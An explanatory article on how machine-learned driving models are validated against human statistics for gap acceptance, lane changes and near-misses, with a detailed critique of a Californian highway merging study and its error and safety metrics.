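# Behavioural validation of machine-learned driving models: comparing predictions with human statistics for gap acceptance, lane changes and near-misses

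## Driving interactions and how a model of them is tested

A driving model is a computer program that predicts or generates the movements of vehicles in traffic. In older models, engineers write the rules, such as a formula for how hard a driver brakes behind a slower car. A machine-learned model acquires most of its behaviour in training, usually from recordings of human drivers. Training adjusts the program step by step until its output resembles the recorded driving.

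Behavioural validation compares a learned driving model with human statistics, such as how often drivers pull out into a five-second gap, change lane behind a slow lorry, or miss another car by less than a second. A valid model produces similar frequencies in similar circumstances. Most published work instead measures the distance between a predicted path and the recorded one, and a model can score well on this measure while driving in a way that no human does.

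### What the models are for

One use of a driving model is in an automated vehicle, whose software must choose a path without knowing what the people around it intend to do. *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) gives the example of a car closing quickly on the vehicle ahead. Its driver will either brake or change lane to overtake, and the software needs to estimate both possibilities.

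The other main use is in simulators, where developers test an automated vehicle among artificial road users before testing it among real ones. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) surveyed the learned models for this purpose in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, and found that mainstream simulators still rely mostly on hand-written rules or replayed recordings for background traffic. A smaller use is in collision investigation, where a model of human performance can help investigators judge whether a person could reasonably have avoided the collision (Cornelisse, 2025, *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*).

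In all these uses, the errors that matter most concern safety. Markkula and Dogar (2022) point out in *Models of Human Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction and Automated Driving* that a simulated car that never reacts late or brakes too hard is safer to follow than one driven by a person, and that an automated vehicle relying on such a benign model may not drive defensively enough. They argue that a model needs to be accurate only in the aspects of human behaviour that strongly affect the outcome of the interaction, and that researchers cannot tell from a machine-learned model alone which aspects those are. Researchers have to find out separately by looking at particular kinds of event.

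### Accepting a gap and changing lane

A driver who wants to turn across oncoming traffic, cross a main road or join a motorway must decide whether to go in front of an approaching vehicle or wait. Traffic engineers call this decision gap acceptance. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Glossary* defines the critical gap as the gap, typically measured in seconds, that a driver accepts half of the time.

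The oldest models treat the critical gap as a strict threshold. Abhishek, Boon and Mandjes (2018), in *Generalized Gap Acceptance Models for Unsignalized Intersections*, describe this classical version, in which side-road drivers take every gap above the threshold and refuse every gap below it. Their own model lets the threshold differ between types of driver and shrink with each failed attempt, because waiting drivers grow impatient. Once drivers differ, a plot of the share who accept against the size of the gap is no longer a step. It becomes an S-shaped acceptance curve, which *Can Global Optimization Strategy Outperform Myopic Strategy for Bayesian Parameter Estimation?* (2020) gives in this form:

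P(accept gap g) = Φ((g − T) / σ)

Here T is the critical gap, σ describes how gradually the curve rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the running total under a bell curve. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives a critical gap of about 6 seconds for crossing a road and about 4 seconds for merging. With T = 6 seconds and an invented σ of 1 second, 16% of drivers accept a gap of 5 seconds, 50% accept 6 seconds and 84% accept 7. A model's curve may sit too far left or right, or it may rise too steeply, in which case the average is right but the model leaves out the hasty drivers who go at 4 seconds.

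The acceptance curve also shifts with the oncoming car's distance. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) had 17 drivers in a simulator press a button for "go" or "wait" when turning left at junctions where a departing truck revealed an oncoming car. The car was 5.5 or 6.5 seconds and 70 or 90 metres away, and drivers were more likely to choose "go" when either the time or the distance was greater. At equal arrival times, the more distant car is moving faster, so these drivers were more willing to turn in front of the faster car. An acceptance curve based on time alone misses this effect, so a model that matches it could still fail at unfamiliar speeds.

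Gap acceptance also varies by place. Rahman, Moomen and Junaed (2025), in *Estimating HCM Default Parameters for Louisiana*, filmed 26 junctions where only the side road has to stop. They estimated the critical headway, the shortest interval in main-road traffic that lets one side-road vehicle enter, at 7.1 to 10.1 seconds depending on the manoeuvre, compared with 4.1 to 7.3 seconds in the national manual. A model that matched these Louisiana drivers perfectly would look overcautious beside the national values, but the difference would not be an error in the model.

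A lane change also involves a gap decision. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions*, separate the decision to change lane from its execution, and note that safe execution needs a sufficient gap in the target lane. Recordings show only the execution, so researchers need a rule for when it starts. Deo and Trivedi count a vehicle as changing lane from 4 seconds before it crosses into the next lane until 4 seconds after. Under that rule, a car one second from the marking is already changing lane, and a model that only extends its sideways drift predicts the lane change correctly. Predicting the same manoeuvre five seconds ahead is much harder, but both results may be called lane-change prediction.

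### Safety margins

Three margins describe how close an interaction came to a collision, each of them in seconds. The time gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed:

time gap = distance ahead / own speed

A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres behind a lorry, has a time gap of 1.5 seconds.

Time to collision (TTC) takes the other vehicle's speed into account. It is the time until contact if both vehicles keep their present speeds:

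TTC = distance ahead / (own speed − speed of vehicle ahead)

If the lorry travels at 25 metres per second, the car closes the 45 metres at 5 metres per second and the TTC is 9 seconds. If both travel at 30, there is no finite TTC, however short the distance. A car 15 metres behind another, both at 30 metres per second, therefore looks safe by TTC, although its time gap of half a second leaves the driver almost no time to react. If the formula uses the two vehicles' positions instead of the distance, it gives a negative value when the vehicle ahead is pulling away. If those positions are measured at the front bumpers, the analyst must also subtract the length of the vehicle ahead.

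Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it:

PET = entry time of the second − exit time of the first

If a left-turning car clears the oncoming lane at 10.0 seconds and the oncoming car reaches the same patch of road at 11.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.2 seconds. Time to collision (TTC) has a value at every instant of an approach, so analysts usually keep the lowest one. PET has a single value per encounter, which can be calculated only once the second car has reached the patch.

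A near-miss is an interaction without contact in which such a margin falls below a stated threshold, such as a TTC of 1.5 seconds. Counting near-misses is useful because, as FHWA notes, crashes are so infrequent and random that waiting for them is a slow way to identify a dangerous junction and cannot be used to assess a road that hasn't been built. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models* takes as its basic event a conflict, an interaction in which one vehicle must take evasive action to avoid a collision, and includes TTC and PET among its proposed measures.

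A report from the U.S. Department of Transportation treats gap-acceptance distributions as secondary indicators of safety, because their connection with crash probability is less credible than that of individual conflicts. A model with a correct acceptance curve has passed a test of ordinary behaviour, but its near-misses need a separate test. Cornelisse reports from a 2025 workshop of specialists that researchers now model ordinary driving quite well but still find rare and dangerous conflicts difficult, probably because the data are sparse and people respond in diverse ways.

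### Displacement error and the averaging problem

The usual score ignores events altogether. Displacement error is the distance between a predicted position and the recorded one. The average displacement error (ADE) is its mean over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is its value at the last step. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging them, so that large errors weigh more:

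RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

These scores make it easy to rank models. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) object that a single number leaves out the qualitative side of behaviour. They ask how low an average error needs to be, and whether a model might score well because of aspects of driving that matter little for safety.

A small calculation shows how a model's score can fail to reflect its behaviour. Suppose that in some situation half of all drivers move one lane over, 3.7 metres sideways, and half stay in their lane, with nothing visible beforehand to distinguish the two groups. The calculation ignores forward motion and compares four models.

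| Model | RMSE | Mean error | Predicted lane changes (human: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 1.85 m | 1.85 m | 1.85 m | 0% |
| Always predicts staying | 2.6 m | 1.85 m | 0% |
| Always predicts changing | 2.6 m | 1.85 m | 100% |
| Picks either outcome at random, half the time each | 2.6 m | 1.85 m | 50% |

The first model is always wrong by 1.85 metres, so its RMSE is 1.85 metres, the lowest of the four. But it places every car astride the lane marking, where no driver intends to remain. The random model is exactly right half the time and wrong by 3.7 metres otherwise, so its RMSE is √(0.5 × 3.7²), or about 2.6 metres. It is the only model that reproduces the human frequency of lane changes, yet it has the same RMSE as two models that get the frequency completely wrong. All four models have the same mean absolute error.

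The single guess with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, so training a model to minimise squared error pulls its predictions towards that mean. Deo and Trivedi describe this effect in overtaking. A driver may accelerate and move into either the left or the right lane, but the average of the two manoeuvres is to accelerate straight at the vehicle ahead.

One remedy, a score known as minADE, lets a model predict several paths and counts only the error of the closest. In the example, a model that lists both outcomes has an error of zero. It would also score zero if it listed both outcomes everywhere, including on stretches where nobody changes lane, because minADE does not depend on how often each outcome should occur.

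Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a better remedy. The model outputs a probability distribution over positions, and its score is minus the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the observed position. Lower is better. In the lane example, a single bell curve centred on 1.85 metres with a standard deviation of 1.85 metres has an NLL of about 2.0. Two equally weighted bell curves, one on each lane centre with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, have an NLL of about 0.4, which reverses the earlier ranking of the two models.

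The two scores have also ranked models in opposite orders in practice. Deo and Trivedi compared two versions of their own network on recordings of Californian motorways, one with a single predicted path and one with separate paths for each manoeuvre. Five seconds ahead, the single-path version had the better RMSE, 4.37 metres against 4.52, but the worse NLL, 4.51 against 4.22. Reporting both scores has since become common, and *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still ranks models by the two together, though it notes that RMSE tends to average the predictions. Deo and Trivedi concede that NLL values have no direct physical meaning, and an improvement of 0.3 does not show whether the model now changes lane more often, brakes more like a person or places cars more precisely within their lanes.

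### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and log replay

Scores of this kind usually come from an open-loop test. The model receives a few seconds of recorded history and predicts the next few seconds, and the evaluator compares the prediction with the recording. The prediction does not affect what the model sees later. If the predicted path drifts slightly towards the adjacent lane, the next test still starts from the recorded position.

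In a closed-loop test, the model drives. At each step it receives the current scene and chooses a movement, which affects the next scene it receives. Small errors can accumulate and may lead the model into situations that no recorded driver encountered. Rahmani and colleagues report mounting evidence that displacement scores from open-loop tests correlate poorly with closed-loop simulation quality. Models with leading prediction scores can behave unsafely once they have to react.

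Log replay is a compromise between the two. The model controls one vehicle, and all the others follow their recorded paths whatever it does. This takes little compute and uses real trajectories for the surrounding traffic, but it distorts near-miss counts. For example, a model might brake gently where the recorded driver did not, at 2 metres per second squared for 2 seconds, with a replayed car 20 metres behind at the same initial speed. The model's car loses 4 metres during the braking and is then 4 metres per second slower, so the replayed car closes the remaining 16 metres in 4 seconds and hits it. A human follower would have slowed down, so the collision is an artefact of log replay.

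Replay can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Deo and Trivedi give a caveat about one of their baselines, a learned driver that earlier researchers had tested one vehicle at a time among replayed neighbours. It had access to the neighbours' true movements throughout the prediction period, and those movements already included the neighbours' responses to what the real driver did.

A closed-loop test in which every vehicle reacts avoids both problems, but no recording shows what should have happened. Evaluators can therefore compare only statistics, such as the distribution of TTC across many simulated continuations of a scene (rollouts). Rahmani and colleagues observe that the field has not agreed on what realism means here. One goal is to match the statistics of real traffic, and another is to react plausibly when an automated vehicle does something that no recorded driver did.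 A model may achieve the first without the second.

### Measuring the difference between two distributions

In an invented example, simulated and human drivers are offered the same gaps, and each group accepts five. The accepted gaps, in seconds, are 3.8, 4.4, 5.1, 5.9 and 7.2 for the humans and 4.9, 6.2, 6.8, 7.5 and 8.3 for the model. At each of these ten values, we can calculate the share of each group's accepted gaps that are at or below it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between the two groups' shares.

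| Gap (s) | Human share at or below | Model share at or below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.6** |
| 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The KS statistic is 0.6 because four of the five human gaps were 5.9 seconds or shorter, compared with one of the model's five. The model may be more cautious than the humans, but five gaps from each are too few to tell. If both sets came from the same population, chance alone would produce a difference of 0.6 or more about 36% of the time. With thousands of gaps, the same statistic would be overwhelming evidence that the populations differ.

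The KS statistic is insensitive to differences in rare events. If TTC falls below 1.5 seconds in 0.1% of human encounters and 1% of the model's, the model has near-misses ten times as often, but the two cumulative distributions differ by only 0.009 at that point.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how easily one could tell human values from model values. If one value is drawn at random, with an equal chance of coming from the humans or the model, the divergence is the average amount of information that the value carries about its source. In bits, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Analysts generally sort the measurements into bins first, and the choice of bins affects the result. For the ten gaps above, the divergence is 0.28 with two bins split at 6 seconds, but 0.05 with three bins split at 5 and 7 seconds. A divergence therefore means little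 without its binning rule, and two divergences are comparable only if the rule was the same.

### The order of a behavioural test

In a behavioural test, the analyst first chooses the events to compare, such as merges, lane changes or conflicts at junctions, and defines each in writing. The analyst then uses the same rule to extract those events from the human recordings and from the model's output. Srinivasan and colleagues insist on this and apply exactly the same procedure to both. If a human lane change requires the car to cross the marking and a simulated one requires only a high predicted probability, the two counts measure different things.

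Comparisons between model and human statistics must account for traffic conditions, because the gaps drivers accept depend on the gaps available. Drivers on a quiet road accept long gaps because most gaps there are long. Estimating an acceptance curve therefore requires data on rejected gaps as well as accepted ones. The analyst must also decide which of the model's predictions to count. If each driver in a given situation has a 30% chance of changing lane, the most likely path for every driver is to stay in lane, so a test that uses only the most likely path will find no lane changes, even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

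A difference between a model and human drivers may also be due to chance, which can be checked by splitting the human data in two and comparing the halves. The difference between the halves is the noise floor, and a gap between model and humans that does not exceed it is no evidence against the model. Fitting and testing on the same data causes the opposite problem, because a good match may then show only that the model can reproduce the data it was fitted to. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications on one family of psychological models of traffic decisions and found that most included no test of their models beyond the data used to fit them.

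Problems with the recordings are the hardest source of error to rule out. A pattern may be specific to one junction, one hour of congestion, one camera or one smoothing procedure, and a model will learn it along with everything else. Held-out data from the same source contain the same pattern and so cannot expose the problem, but a second human recording from another place or instrument can. If the model departs from its own training recordings, the fault lies with the model or with how it was run. If it matches them and differs from the second recording by about as much as the two recordings differ from each other, it has learned its drivers faithfully, but it remains unclear whether those drivers, or the instruments that measured them, were typical.

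## Highway merging in California: three predictors compared with recorded drivers

When a car joins a motorway from a ramp, a driver already in the outermost lane can pass ahead of it, drop back or move over. Srinivasan, Hasan and Lin (2021), in *Comparing merging behaviors observed in naturalistic data*, tested one trajectory predictor on such encounters and found that it reproduced which car goes first but not drivers' tendency to move over. In the journal article *Beyond RMSE* (2023), Srinivasan and colleagues extended the method to three predictors, a second kind of lane change and a count of very close passes. They knew of no earlier work that explicitly analysed these patterns in recorded traffic or in the output of learned models.

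### Two roads in 2005

The recordings come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government programme that filmed traffic from tall buildings and used software to extract every vehicle's position ten times a second. The Federal Highway Administration describes the two sites in its *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) and *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006). The vehicle counts come from Srinivasan and colleagues.

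| | US-101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Los Angeles, southbound | Emeryville, near San Francisco, eastbound |
| Date | 15 June 2005 | 13 April 2005 |
| Hours | 7:50–8:35 a.m. | 4:00–4:15 and 5:00–5:30 p.m. |
| Length | 640 m | 500 m |
| Lanes | Five, plus an extra lane between an on-ramp and an off-ramp | Six, one of them for high-occupancy vehicles |
| Vehicles in the behavioural comparison | 1,667 | 1,268 |
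| Of these, vehicles entering from the ramp | 111 | 147 |

The programme had a particular interest in merging. According to the Federal Highway Administration, simulators of the time tended to predict too much congestion because their merging rules left out cooperation between drivers. A learned model whose simulated drivers never let others merge could make the same error.

Srinivasan and colleagues trained all three predictors on 70% of the data, kept 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and ran the behavioural comparison on the combined validation and test data. Each model receives 3 seconds of recorded movement and predicts the next 5.

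### The three predictors

CSP-LSTM (convolutional social pooling with long short-term memory) is a network by Deo and Trivedi. Its long short-term memory component reads each car's track step by step and condenses it into a list of numbers. The network places the neighbours' lists in a grid of 13 rows and 3 lanes around the car whose path it is predicting. Each row is 15 feet (4.6 metres) long, about one car length. A convolutional layer then applies the same small filter across the whole grid, so what the network learns about a car two lengths ahead partly applies to one three lengths ahead. The network outputs a path and a probability for each of six manoeuvres: keeping lane, moving left or moving right, each with or without braking.

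BIP-KM, short for Bayesian inverse planning with kinematic models, works from a map. It lists the goals open to a car, such as staying in lane, changing lane or taking the exit, and computes a physically possible path to each. It then compares these paths with what the car has actually done and updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule:

P(goal given movement) ∝ P(movement given goal) × P(goal)

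Antonello, Dobre and colleagues (2022), in *Flash*, describe a closely related system that models the difference between expected and observed position as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. Suppose a car is 0.4 metres from where the lane-keeping path would put it and exactly where the lane-changing path would. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, one such observation raises the probability of a lane change to 62%, and three in a row raise it to 82%, leaving aside the system's other adjustments. BIP-KM itself predicts each car separately, without accounting for other traffic.

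IPBT (interactive prediction from basis trajectories) also estimates goals from past movement, but its neural network blends many candidate paths and speed profiles into its predictions. It then checks whether the predicted paths of different vehicles collide and revises them. Of the three models, only IPBT has an explicit collision check.

| Seconds ahead | CSP-LSTM, RMSE (m) | IPBT, RMSE (m) | BIP-KM, RMSE (m) |
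|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 4.49 | 5.62 | 6.21 |

CSP-LSTM has the lowest error at every horizon, while the other two predictors swap ranks between 3 and 4 seconds. Deo and Trivedi's constant-velocity baseline had an error of 6.68 metres at 5 seconds on their own split of the same recordings, and BIP-KM is only slightly better.

### Who goes first

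For every merge, Srinivasan and colleagues start from the moment when the car from the ramp has completed its move into the highway lane, and look back from it by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. At each of these times they calculate how far the merging car is ahead in the race to the merging point:

lead time = (highway car's distance / highway car's speed) − (merging car's distance / merging car's speed)

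A highway car 60 metres away at 20 metres per second would arrive in 3 seconds. A merging car 40 metres away at 16 metres per second would arrive in 2.5 seconds, so its lead time is half a second. A negative lead time means that the highway car would arrive first.

In the recordings, the car with a clear lead always went first. All three models reproduced the curve that relates lead time to merge order, with a coefficient of determination (R²) above 0.99 on both roads. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than the human average.

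Much of this agreement follows from the cars' speeds and distances. If a merging car is 5 seconds from the merging point and has a 2-second lead, a highway car travelling at 20 metres per second is 140 metres from that point. To arrive first, the highway car would have to average more than 28 metres per second, which is hardly possible in rush-hour traffic. Any model that keeps speeds roughly constant will get such cases right, and BIP-KM passes the test without any information about the other car. Srinivasan and colleagues fairly take the result as evidence that the three models are equally good at this behaviour, but the test cannot show whether a model captures interaction between drivers, since a non-interactive model also passes it.

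R² also gives little weight to tied encounters (lead time 0), the only ones in which the drivers have anything to negotiate. Suppose the analyst measures the curve at eleven lead times from −5 to +5 seconds, and human merging cars go first in 0% of encounters up to −2 seconds, 10% at −1, 50% at 0, 90% at +1 and 100% from +2 onwards. A model that matches every point except the middle one, where it sends the merging car first 65% of the time, still has an R² of 0.99.

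A sharper test of merge order needs a human tendency that cannot be explained by assuming both cars hold their speed. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) uses one from an earlier experiment, in which pairs of people drove towards a merging point in a simulator. They had pedals but no steering, and neither had right of way. The experiment separately varied the difference in the cars' initial speeds and how far ahead one car would be at the merging point if neither changed speed. People were more likely to go first when their projected lead was larger, but at the same projected lead they were less likely to go first when their car was the faster one. A faster car with the same projected lead starts further back, which may be why its driver gives way more often.

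Mohammad and colleagues gave the same task to two large language models, programs trained mainly on text. These were OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Once a second, each model received a written description of the speeds and distances and returned a plan of acceleration for the next 4 seconds, of which the simulator carried out the first. Separate copies of the same model drove the two cars, so this was a closed-loop test. A regression on 962 human trials gave these results, with collisions excluded from the first three rows:

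| | Human drivers | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of projected lead on going first | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Effect of higher speed on going first | −3.30 | −0.57 (not significant) | +2.12 |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |

Both models reproduce the effect of projected lead, the part that corresponds to the Californian test. Neither reproduces the effect of speed, and Gemini's speed effect is in the wrong direction. Gemini's average gap is within a centimetre of the human one, but only because the average leaves out the quarter of its trials that ended in a crash (last two rows).

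The result also depends on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers removed the step in which o3 explicitly chooses whether to merge first or yield, its response to speed became human-like. Each such variant had only 55 trials. The task involves no lane changes, so it tests only negotiation over speed.

### Moving over for a merging car

Srinivasan and colleagues call an encounter a conflict if the two cars would reach the merging point within 1 second of each other. For each look-back time, they count how many highway cars leave the outermost lane before the merge is complete, and compare conflicts with other encounters. If drivers move over out of courtesy, lane changes should be more common in conflicts. But the count includes every lane change in the period. Some drivers move over to keep their speed or because the merging car looks aggressive, and the recordings do not distinguish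 these motives.

The human effect was fragile. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, gave a significant result on US-101 with a look-back of 5 seconds (p = 0.0367), but not with shorter look-backs or with any look-back on I-80. With two roads and five look-back times, that is one significant result out of ten. If there were no courtesy effect and the ten tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value this low about 31% of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower because the look-back periods overlap, but the result is still well above the 0.005 threshold that the usual correction for ten tests would set.

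The test also assumes that the observations are independent. Srinivasan and colleagues report 653 lane changes out of the outermost lane on I-80 and another 1,635 elsewhere on the road, made by 1,268 vehicles over 500 metres. That is 1.8 lane changes per vehicle in congested traffic, so the totals probably include some manoeuvres more than once, for instance once for each look-back time. If a single lane change also counts towards several merging cars within one test, the p-value is too low.

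None of the three models showed a significant difference between conflicts and other encounters, and Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the models fail to learn this long-range interaction. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because a second group of human drivers of the same size would show a significant difference only about 55% of the time, even if the true courtesy effect is as large as the one on US-101. A better test would estimate the size of the effect for humans and for each model, with a margin of error, and compare the estimates directly.

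There are nevertheless good reasons to expect two of the models to fail. BIP-KM has no information about the merging car. CSP-LSTM receives only neighbours within 90 feet (27 metres) ahead or behind. If the highway car is 100 metres from the merging point at 20 metres per second and the merging car is 60 metres away at 12 metres per second, they will arrive at the same moment. But they are still 40 metres apart, so the merging car is missing from CSP-LSTM's input and the model cannot respond to it.

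The overall number of lane changes is firmer evidence than the courtesy effect. CSP-LSTM, the model with the best RMSE, predicted very few lane changes in merging scenes on both roads, always fewer than IPBT and BIP-KM. Human lane changes became more frequent as the look-back period grew. No model fully reproduced this increase, although IPBT came close in conflicts on I-80 for periods of up to 4 seconds.

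### What the most likely path leaves out

This last finding depends on how the models were scored. All three output several possible paths with probabilities, but Srinivasan and colleagues used only the most likely path, both to calculate RMSE and to count events. This method can miss lane changes even when they are more likely than not. If CSP-LSTM gave each of 100 cars in a middle lane a 45% chance of staying, a 40% chance of moving left and a 15% chance of moving right, the expected number of lane changes would be 55, but this method would count none.

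Deo and Trivedi show a real case of this kind, in which a car is in a slow lane and the lane to its right is moving faster. Their network gives a high probability to staying in the lane and braking, and a small probability to overtaking on the right. The overtaking probability grows as the adjacent car moves away and leaves room. This is a sensible response to the traffic, but it is lost when only the most likely path is considered.

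The same omission improves a model's RMSE, which favours averaged predictions. *DiPA* (Knittel, Hawasly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a merge. Lane changes are also so rare that errors on them hardly affect the overall error. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Hasan, Solernou and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the 5-second error of a CSP network on NGSIM by manoeuvre. The error was 3.72 metres for cars that kept their lane, 4.18 for merging cars, 5.88 for left lane changes and 7.76 for right lane changes. The overall error was 3.87 metres, close to the lane-keeping figure.

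Scoring the most likely path can be justified because some planning software uses only that path, and would ignore a lane change with a probability of 40% if another path were more likely. The finding therefore applies to one way of using CSP-LSTM, and does not show that the network has failed to learn when people change lane.

To test what the network has learned, an analyst can add up the predicted probabilities of lane changes and compare the total with the human count, or draw one path at random for each car according to the probabilities. Both methods need accurate probabilities, but Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *ModeSeq* that the usual winner-take-all training, in which only the best of several predicted paths counts, leaves the models' confidence in each path uncalibrated. A model may then predict the right manoeuvres with the wrong frequencies. An analyst can also check,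 without using the probabilities, whether the predictions include the alternative manoeuvres at all. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) introduces a measure of whether a model's joint predictions for two vehicles cover the different orders in which they could pass, and applies it to two leading predictors and two baselines.

### Changing lane behind a slower vehicle

Away from the ramp, Srinivasan and colleagues counted moves into the next faster lane and plotted them against the TTC to the vehicle ahead. A driver closing in on a slower vehicle has a reason to overtake, so lane changes should become more common as a positive TTC falls towards zero. When the vehicle ahead is pulling away, TTC is negative and the driver no longer has that reason. A car 50 metres behind another and closing at 0.1 metres per second has a TTC of +500 seconds, while one falling back at the same rate has a TTC of −500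 seconds, so two nearly identical situations lie at opposite ends of the plot.

Drivers on US-101 changed lane more often at low TTC, as expected, particularly over the longer periods. Drivers on I-80 changed lane at a steady rate whatever the TTC, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to congestion, since drivers who want to overtake often have no room to do so. On US-101, IPBT predicted a steady rate, much like the human pattern on I-80, while CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced the US-101 pattern considerably better. On I-80, BIP-KM overestimated the probability of lane changes and was the weakest of the three, and none of the models matched the human drivers beyond a period of 1 second.

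BIP-KM's success on US-101 is puzzling if the test measures how drivers react to the vehicle ahead, because the model has no information about that vehicle. It may have detected lane changes already under way, since a car that has started to drift left is likely both to be behind a slower vehicle and to complete the lane change. A test of the reaction itself would include only cars that have not yet begun to move sideways.

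Comparing the two roads shows why the circumstances of a lane change matter as well as the rate. *REARL* (2026), a method that uses language models to improve simulated highway traffic, checks the average time gap and overall lane-change rate, among other measures, against real data. A simulated driver could match both averages while changing lanes on empty roads and staying behind lorries. The rate also excludes lane changes that end in a collision, so it has to be read alongside a crash count.

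### Coming within 0.3 metres

In the final test, of safety, Srinivasan and colleagues drew a box around every vehicle, extended it by 0.3 metres (one foot) on all sides, and counted an unsafe interaction whenever another vehicle entered the box. They did this first with the recorded positions and then with each car in turn moved to its predicted position, and counted lane changes separately from other driving. All the rates were below 1%. Human drivers had more unsafe interactions on crowded I-80 than on US-101, and the models generally had more than human drivers on both roads. CSP-LSTM did badly in merging scenes on I-80. BIP-KM did about as well as IPBT in most merging cases, although only IPBT checks for collisions.

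In this count, as in any log replay, all the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so none of them brakes for a predicted car that moves into a gap the real driver did not take. Where the real driver did change lane, the neighbouring vehicles in the recording made room, which benefits a model that copies the manoeuvre. The count therefore penalises departures from the recorded path, whether or not they are dangerous.

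In dense traffic, the intrusion count also partly reflects displacement error. Two cars in a queue may be only 5 metres apart, and CSP-LSTM's typical error at 5 seconds is 4.5 metres, so an ordinary forecasting error can put one car against the other. One way to separate the two effects would be to shift the recorded human paths at random by errors of the same size and count the intrusions again. The model's count would be evidence of a lack of caution only if it were higher than the count for these shifted paths. Measurement errors in NGSIM also add some false intrusions to the human total.

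*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) describes counts of this kind as almost entirely absent from the prediction literature. It calculates three from predicted positions in merging areas: how often time to collision falls below a threshold, how often a driver would have to brake harder than a set rate to avoid a crash, and how often vehicles collide. The first two detect danger well before contact, so they depend less on the last few metres of a forecast than the 0.3-metre box does.

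### Unseen vehicles on familiar roads

All the human and model figures come from vehicles that were not in the training set. Srinivasan and colleagues used the split recommended with Deo and Trivedi's public code. Antonello and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Srinivasan's, state that they split NGSIM 70-10-20 by vehicle number, as in earlier work, and Knittel and colleagues divide the vehicles in the same way. Deo and Trivedi's original test set was a quarter of the trajectories from each 15-minute recording. In these splits, the training and test vehicles come from the same roads and time periods.

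A test car therefore drives on the same stretch of road and in the same quarter of an hour as the training cars, often beside them. If the split assigns vehicles at random, the other car in a test car's merge has a 70% chance of being a training car. When it is, the model has already learned from that car's movements, including its reaction to the test car. Testing on such a held-out set can show that a model has memorised individual paths, but not that it has learned the layout of two particular ramps, the speed of traffic on one morning or the errors of one set of cameras.

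Deo and Trivedi tried one stricter test. They removed from the training data every scene with a car at an odd-numbered grid position in the predicted car's own lane, and from the test data every scene with a car at an even-numbered one, so that no arrangement of cars in the test set occurred in training. Their network's error rose, but much less than that of an older design without the convolutional layer. This is evidence that the network can handle unfamiliar spacing on roads in its training data.

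Comparing the two Californian roads is more informative than testing the models on held-out vehicles. Human drivers behaved differently on the two roads, and a model that predicts one road's pattern on the other makes an error that pooled figures would hide. But the roads differ in congestion, layout, time of day and number of lanes, so two sites cannot show which of these explains the difference in behaviour. The recordings would allow a partial check, because each covers the build-up of congestion in three 15-minute periods. If congestion is the reason, drivers on US-101 at 8:30 should behave more like those on I-80 than drivers on US-101 at 7:50 do.

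Another check is to train a model on some locations and test it on others. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) does this with highD and exiD, two sets of drone recordings from German motorways. Its models are trained on four locations from each set and tested on two others from highD and three from exiD. The training and test data share no vehicles or stretches of road, but they come from the same country and were recorded by the same method.

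## German motorway lane changes: a driver model with learned rewards

Some automated vehicles use an interaction-aware controller, which uses a driver model to estimate how nearby drivers would respond to each action the vehicle could take, then chooses the best action. In *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles* (2022; preprint 2021), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink took the driver model from one such controller and ran it in recorded scenes in which a human driver had changed lane. In 41.7% of these scenes, the simulated driver hit another vehicle or left the road. The article also sets out a general workflow for such tests, whereas the earlier merging study by Srinivasan and colleagues only compared specific events.

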